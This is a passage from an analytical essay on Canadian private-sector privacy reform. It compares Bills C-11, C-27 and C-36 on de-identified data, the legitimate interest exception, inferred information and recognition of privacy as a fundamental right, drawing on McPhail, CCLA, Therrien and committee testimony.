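C-11 treated data as de-identified only if nobody could reasonably be expected to identify a person from it, even by combining it with other information. C-27 required only that the data not identify anyone directly. McPhail told the committee that a postal code, a gender and a few other facts can be enough to identify her without her name. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, also recommended a broader definition. Models in the Lermen study identified people from text that contained no names, which supports McPhail and Citizen Lab.

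One advantage of the weaker definition was that its lower threshold kept more data inside the law, because C-27 generally treated de-identified data as personal information. But the bill made exceptions, and it let organizations use de-identified data for research or disclose it for "socially beneficial purposes" without consent. The lower threshold meant less protection in those cases.

C-27 did not cover anonymized data, which it defined strictly as data from which nobody could identify a person by any means. McPhail objected that the Commissioner would have had no clear power to check whether a company had met this standard. The bill also counted anonymization as a form of disposal. If the loyalty programme's member asked the supermarket to delete her records, the supermarket could have anonymized them and kept using them, even though she probably wanted them erased.

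Even perfect anonymization would not solve the problems with groups. The supermarket could discover the link between late-night shopping and unpaid bills from data that identified nobody, and a lender could then apply it to real people. This is why Bailey and colleagues wanted anonymized data kept within the law. That risk is a good reason to regulate how organizations use such findings, but it does not show that every anonymous statistic drawn from personal data, such as a hospital's count of flu patients, should count as personal information.

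### The case for exceptions

Supporters of exceptions to consent point out, and McPhail accepts, that people agree to most requests without reading them. Asking for consent to every routine use adds more requests but little control. CIPPIC makes this point about C-36, writing that a legitimate interest exception "avoids pretending that every modern data practice rests on meaningful consent". Businesses have a more practical reason to support the exception, which Baker McKenzie (2026) expects to give organizations more flexibility in their operations.

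At the October 2023 hearing, the Liberal MP Iqwinder Gaheer told McPhail that without such an exception there would be no Google Street View. Google cannot ask every pedestrian for permission before its car drives past. McPhail, who had just called for the exception's removal, gave a more moderate answer. If organizations were to decide for themselves what was in their legitimate interest, they should at least have to tell people and justify their decision to the public.

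Street View has operated in Canada since 2009 under PIPEDA, which has no legitimate interest exception, so Gaheer's example is weaker than it looks. But PIPEDA does allow implied consent, and the brief called for narrowing or removing that too. Without either one, a service like Street View would have had trouble finding a legal basis, since passers-by have not requested it. Scassa's position, which is to remove implied consent but keep a legitimate interest exception with firm conditions, is easier to defend. Vivek Krishnamurthy, another law professor at the hearing, said European companies rely on legitimate interest extensively and that, as far as he knew, it was their main legal basis for acquiring AI training data. He added that European law surrounds it with more protections than C-27 did, such as impact assessments. McPhail would go further and accept such exceptions only under a law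 that treats privacy as a right.

### What C-36 changes

C-36 widens the legitimate interest exception but adds conditions to it. Organizations could disclose data under the exception as well as collect and use it, so the supermarket could pass purchase records to another company without customers' consent. They would only have to weigh their interest against "reasonably foreseeable" harms, whereas C-27 referred to any potential harm. However, an organization would first have to describe its interest in writing and carry out a privacy impact assessment, a study of how the activity could harm people. The regulator could ask to see both. Miller Thomson, a law firm, notes that public privacy policies would also have to describe activities that rely on the exception. This partly meets McPhail's demand in her answer to Gaheer, although the assessment itself would not have to be public.

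The ban on using the exception to influence people remains, and it should stop the supermarket from relying on legitimate interest to target a customer with advertisements. It would do less to prevent the kind of sorting the brief warns about, because a lender that uses shopping data to reject a loan applicant is not trying to change the applicant's behaviour.

Bill C-36 is stricter than C-27 about de-identified data, which would always remain personal information, and it drops the exception for socially beneficial purposes. Anonymized data would still be outside the law, and the definition of anonymizing is looser than C-27's because an organization would only have to remove any "reasonably foreseeable risk" of identification. The rules on implied consent, new purposes and understanding are almost the same as in C-27.

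The most useful change for McPhail's argument is that the definition of personal information now expressly includes information "inferred about the individual". If the supermarket concluded that its customer was pregnant, she could ask to see that conclusion and have it corrected if wrong. Her husband would formally have the same rights over a guess about his diabetes, but he would first have to suspect that the supermarket had made one. The bill does not expressly say that making an inference counts as collecting information, so it is unclear whether the supermarket would need consent before making one.

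Unforeseeable uses remain a problem, because the exception for internal research would still let the supermarket train a model on de-identified purchases without consent. C-36 also does little about the two group problems, because the access and correction rights belong to individuals and the impact assessment has to consider only adverse effects on "the individual". Section 12 could help slightly, since it limits organizations to appropriate purposes whether or not they have consent. C-27 gave a fixed list of factors for judging whether a purpose is appropriate, while C-36 requires organizations to consider "all relevant factors". A regulator could decide that harm to a group is relevant, although the section doesn't explicitly include it.

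Bailey and colleagues had looked to AI regulation to address harm to groups. They thought C-27's AI statute was a step in the right direction but badly underdeveloped, and they recommended auditing AI systems for their effects on privacy and equality. They also wanted protection for whole groups, including those that an algorithm creates. C-36 has no AI statute that Parliament could add these measures to.

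## What would recognizing privacy as a human right change?

Recognizing privacy as a human right would matter most in close cases, where a regulator or court must decide whether a company's plans justify an intrusion. McPhail hoped for a broader effect, because she thought a law that gave privacy the weight of a right could safely rely less on consent. In her view, neither C-11 nor C-27 gave privacy that weight.

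### A demand older than the bills

Alford-Duguid and McPhail (2020) made this demand in *Submission regarding Ontario Private Sector Privacy Reform* in October 2020, a month before the federal government tabled C-11. They urged Ontario, which was considering its own privacy law, to recognize a human right to privacy. They wanted the law to treat privacy as something people deserve, "not a commodity to be bartered or balanced against corporate interests". They accepted that companies have legitimate interests in data and left the details of the right to the legislature. They also expected such a law to age better, because people's interest in privacy stays the same when technology changes. CCLA asked British Columbia for the same recognition that year.

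Recognizing privacy as a human right was also the first of McPhail's hopes for C-27 in her June 2022 CCLA post. The fullest version of her argument is in the 2023 joint brief. A footnote in Bailey and colleagues attributes some of the human rights points to McPhail's unpublished work at CCLA, so this part of the brief probably reflects her own thinking more closely than the rest.

Her former colleagues Konikoff, Alford-Duguid and Mendelsohn Aviv (2023) made the same demand in the first of 23 recommendations in the CCLA's own brief, *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology regarding Bill C-27*. They were blunter than the joint brief, writing that privacy must prevail over commercial interests.

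### Why a right should weigh more

Some uses of data will go ahead without consent, and the joint brief argues that the law must then weigh the company's interest against the person's. Bailey and colleagues hold that a right "necessarily weighs more heavily in the balance" than an interest, because nobody may legitimately ask a person to trade a right away for convenience or profit. On their account, the GDPR can allow companies to process data without consent because it weighs business interests against a recognized right. The Canadian bills copied the GDPR's exceptions to consent but did not include the right that made those exceptions acceptable.

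This explains why McPhail could criticize consent and still oppose exceptions to it. Consent protects people poorly, but an exception removes even that protection, and the bills don't replace it with anything as strong. Daniel Therrien held a similar view as Privacy Commissioner. In its submission on C-11, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2021) wrote that privacy protection "cannot hinge on consent alone". It supported an exception for legitimate business purposes, but only in a law based on rights.

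The brief only partly follows this reasoning. It asks Parliament both to recognize the right and to delete the legitimate interest exception, even though recognition was supposed to make such exceptions acceptable. Its claim about trading rights away is also too strong, because the supermarket's loyalty programme involves such a trade and the brief would keep consent as a basis for arrangements like it. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that people may choose to give up some privacy, but that a company needs a better reason than profit to take it without asking.

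The comparison with Europe supports the brief less than it seems to. Under the GDPR, a company can rely on its legitimate interest unless the person's interests or fundamental rights override it. Under C-27, the company's interest had to outweigh any potential adverse effect on the person, so the company could not have used the exception if the two were equal. Éloïse Gratton, a lawyer who advises large companies on privacy, told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in October 2023 that C-27's exception was narrower than Europe's.

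C-27's test counted only adverse effects. If a supermarket works out that a customer is pregnant and never acts on it, she may struggle to show an adverse effect. A right to privacy would give her a reason to object to the inference itself.

### A gateway to other rights

Bailey and colleagues call privacy a "gateway right", meaning that people need it to exercise other rights, such as free expression. For example, an employee who suspects that a company is recording what she reads, and might sell the record, may avoid websites about joining a union.

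The brief's example for equality is "carding", in which police stop people and record their details. When officers use race to decide whom to stop, Black and Indigenous people end up in police databases more often, which exposes them to more police attention. A privacy law for businesses would not stop carding, but Bailey and colleagues argue that police increasingly use data and AI tools from private companies, as the RCMP did with Clearview AI.

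Another of their examples fits less well. They cite a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, which found that Google searches for names associated with Black people were 25% more likely to bring up an ad suggesting a criminal record. The ads were harmful, but the advertising system needed only a name that somebody else had typed. Stricter limits on collecting data about people with those names might have changed little, and a law against discriminatory advertising would have addressed the problem more directly.

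### What would the label add?

Canadian courts already describe privacy laws as quasi-constitutional, which means the courts interpret these laws generously because they protect something important. The purpose clauses of PIPEDA, C-11 and C-27 also mention a "right of privacy", alongside organizations' need to use personal information. Konikoff and colleagues were therefore wrong to write that the body of the CPPA did not mention the right. In a House speech recorded on openparliament.ca, an MP also wrongly claimed that C-27 did not mention rights at all.

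The joint brief is also a little misleading here. It contrasts its preferred purpose, "to ensure that the fundamental human right to privacy is respected", with C-27's aim to "support and promote electronic commerce by protecting personal information". But the C-27 wording comes from the CPPA's long title, and the purpose clause, section 5, was more balanced.

But critics objected to balancing privacy against commercial interests. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner explained in 2021 that courts had read PIPEDA's purpose clause to mean that privacy rights must be "reconciled" with those interests. Therrien thought this was a reasonable reading of what Parliament had written in 2000. Because the text requires judges to accommodate both, even a generous interpretation can protect privacy only to a limited extent. Therrien believed that a law could usually serve both, but that rights should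 prevail when it could not.

Even then, a right in an ordinary statute would be weaker than its European counterpart, which has a constitutional basis in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Teresa Scassa points out in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Data Protection in Canada* that Canada has no constitutional right to privacy beyond section 8 of its own Charter. Section 8 protects people from searches by the state, but companies can use the Charter's protection of expression to challenge a privacy law. In 2013, the Supreme Court of Canada called Alberta's private-sector privacy law quasi-constitutional but still struck it down for restricting a union's expression. Calling privacy fundamental would not rule out such a result, although it could help a government justify a privacy law's limits on expression.

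*Getting Personal*, a study by the economic policy think tank C.D. Howe Institute, argued that more restrictive amendments to C-27 could slow Canada's economic growth without visibly improving privacy. That is a reasonable worry about amendments that forbid particular uses of data. It is harder to see how a purpose clause could both slow growth and leave privacy no better protected.

### Can a trade law protect a right?

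A more technical objection is based on Canada's constitution, which gives Parliament power over trade and commerce and the provinces power over property and civil rights. Parliament relies on its trade power to regulate how businesses handle personal data. The more openly a federal law aims to protect a human right, the less it looks like a law about trade. It is unclear who first raised this objection to Therrien's amendments to C-11, and the IAPP's managing director for Canada claimed not to know in a May 2022 column.

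Therrien's office hired two lawyers to examine the question. Addario and Secter (2022), in *The Constitutional Validity of Bill C-11, the Digital Charter Implementation Act*, explain that a court would first identify the law's main purpose and effect, then ask five questions:

- Is the law part of a general regulatory scheme?
- Does an agency oversee the scheme?
- Does the law concern trade as a whole and not a single industry?
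- Would the provinces be constitutionally unable to create the scheme themselves?
- Would leaving out a province endanger the scheme elsewhere?

Addario and Secter accepted part of the objection. They wrote that the trade power could not support protecting privacy for its own sake, which is not an economic aim, but could support protecting it to sustain the economy, because people are less willing to do business online when the law does not protect their data. They also wrote that Parliament and the provinces can both regulate privacy, each for its own purposes. They concluded that C-11 would be valid with or without Therrien's amendments, one of which added "the fundamental right of privacy" to section 5.

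The lawyers' opinion supports Therrien's wording better than McPhail's. His purpose clause kept confidence in information-based commerce as an aim, and they still advised him to tie his preamble more closely to economic growth. The joint brief's clause mentions commerce only as the setting in which companies handle data. A court might uphold it, since it would look at the whole act, but the clause would be riskier. The safest way to put the right into federal law is to present it as good for business, the emphasis McPhail wanted to remove.

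The opinion is also limited as evidence because Therrien's office commissioned it to test amendments the office itself had proposed, and because no court had ruled on whether PIPEDA was valid.

### The 2023 offer

Philippe Dufresne, who succeeded Therrien as Privacy Commissioner, asked the industry committee in September 2023 to put the fundamental right to privacy into C-27's preamble and purpose clause (openparliament.ca). On 26 September, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, promised the committee an amendment recognizing that right. A letter with more detail followed in October.

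The promised change was small. Mark Schaan, a senior official in Champagne's department, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 17 October that it would probably add the word "fundamental" to section 5. The Conservative MP Rick Perkins objected that the clause would still treat the right and the needs of organizations as equal, because it joined them with "and". Schaan replied that "and" meant a company had to satisfy both tests, and that its needs could not come at the expense of the right. Perkins pointed out that the amendment would not say so. He had the better argument, because nothing in the sentence would have ranked the right above those needs.

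Therrien, by then a private lawyer, testified a week later that changing the preamble and the purpose clause was "not sufficient". He also wanted to rewrite section 12, the rule on appropriate purposes, which took into account whether a company had less intrusive means "at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits". A shop that used facial recognition to catch thieves could have argued that extra guards were not an alternative because they cost twice as much. If privacy is a fundamental right, the shop may have to accept the higher cost.

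Therrien also wanted an amendment allowing financial penalties for every breach of section 12, and preferably for every breach of the act. Without such penalties, he said, recognizing privacy as a human right would be "a pious wish, without real consequences".

CCLA's brief proposed cutting more of section 12, including the factor of whether a purpose represents a legitimate business need. This could have backfired, because a regulator can use that factor to reject a purpose that serves no such need.

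### What C-36 recognizes

C-27 died before Parliament could adopt Champagne's amendment, but Bill C-36 contains almost exactly what Schaan described. Its section 5 recognizes "the fundamental right of privacy of individuals" and still joins that right to the needs of organizations with the word "and". The long title still describes the bill as supporting and promoting commerce, now "digital" instead of "electronic". The bill has no preamble.

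Section 12 keeps the wording on comparable costs and benefits that Therrien had criticized. Its list of factors is now open-ended, so a regulator could consider the fundamental right to privacy, but the section does not mention that right.

Section 86 may do more to limit the right in practice. It lists what the new privacy regulator must consider, where relevant, when using its powers. The list includes the purpose of the act, the sensitivity of the data and the best interests of children, as well as Canada's international trade obligations and "the importance of supporting economic growth, competition and innovation in the Canadian marketplace". If the regulator found that a company had unlawfully trained an AI model on customers' data, it might have to consider innovation before ordering the company to stop. The regulator would also have to consider the fundamental right, as part of the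 act's purpose, but the section gives it no priority.

C-36 would also move oversight of private-sector privacy, and with it this weighing, from the Privacy Commissioner to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. The cabinet would designate one of the Commission's members as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. The current Privacy Commissioner is an officer of Parliament, whose appointment both houses must approve. In Canadian Lawyer's *Bill C-36 mixes the old with the new in Canada's privacy overhaul*, the privacy lawyer Antoine Guilmain calls the new body a "super regulator" that would be much closer to the government. He adds that it would need time to build the expertise that the Privacy Commissioner's office has gained over 25 years.

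Digital Watch's *Canada seeks stronger privacy rights through new digital governance law* reports the government's argument that the existing law is too old for AI, automated decisions, deepfakes and the mass collection of children's data. The Department of Justice's Charter Statement of August 2026 says that the bill balances individuals' interests in protecting their data with organizations' needs. McPhail had objected to this language since 2020. But the government has a legal reason to use it, because the passage explains why the bill's limits on companies' freedom of expression are proportionate.

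The day after the government tabled C-36, CCLA called the recognition "purely rhetorical" and said other provisions undermined it. CCLA objected to making commercial interests and trade obligations core considerations, and to reducing the Privacy Commissioner's role. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, welcomed the recognition but also opposed moving enforcement away from the Commissioner.

"Purely rhetorical" is a slight overstatement, because the regulator would have to consider the act's purpose in its decisions, and a court could use section 5 to settle an ambiguous provision in a person's favour. But CCLA is right that the bill gives neither of them a rule for resolving conflicts between the right and a company's needs. Parliament could fix this by adding a sentence to section 5 stating that the right prevails. Even the version Therrien proposed in 2021 did not include such a sentence.
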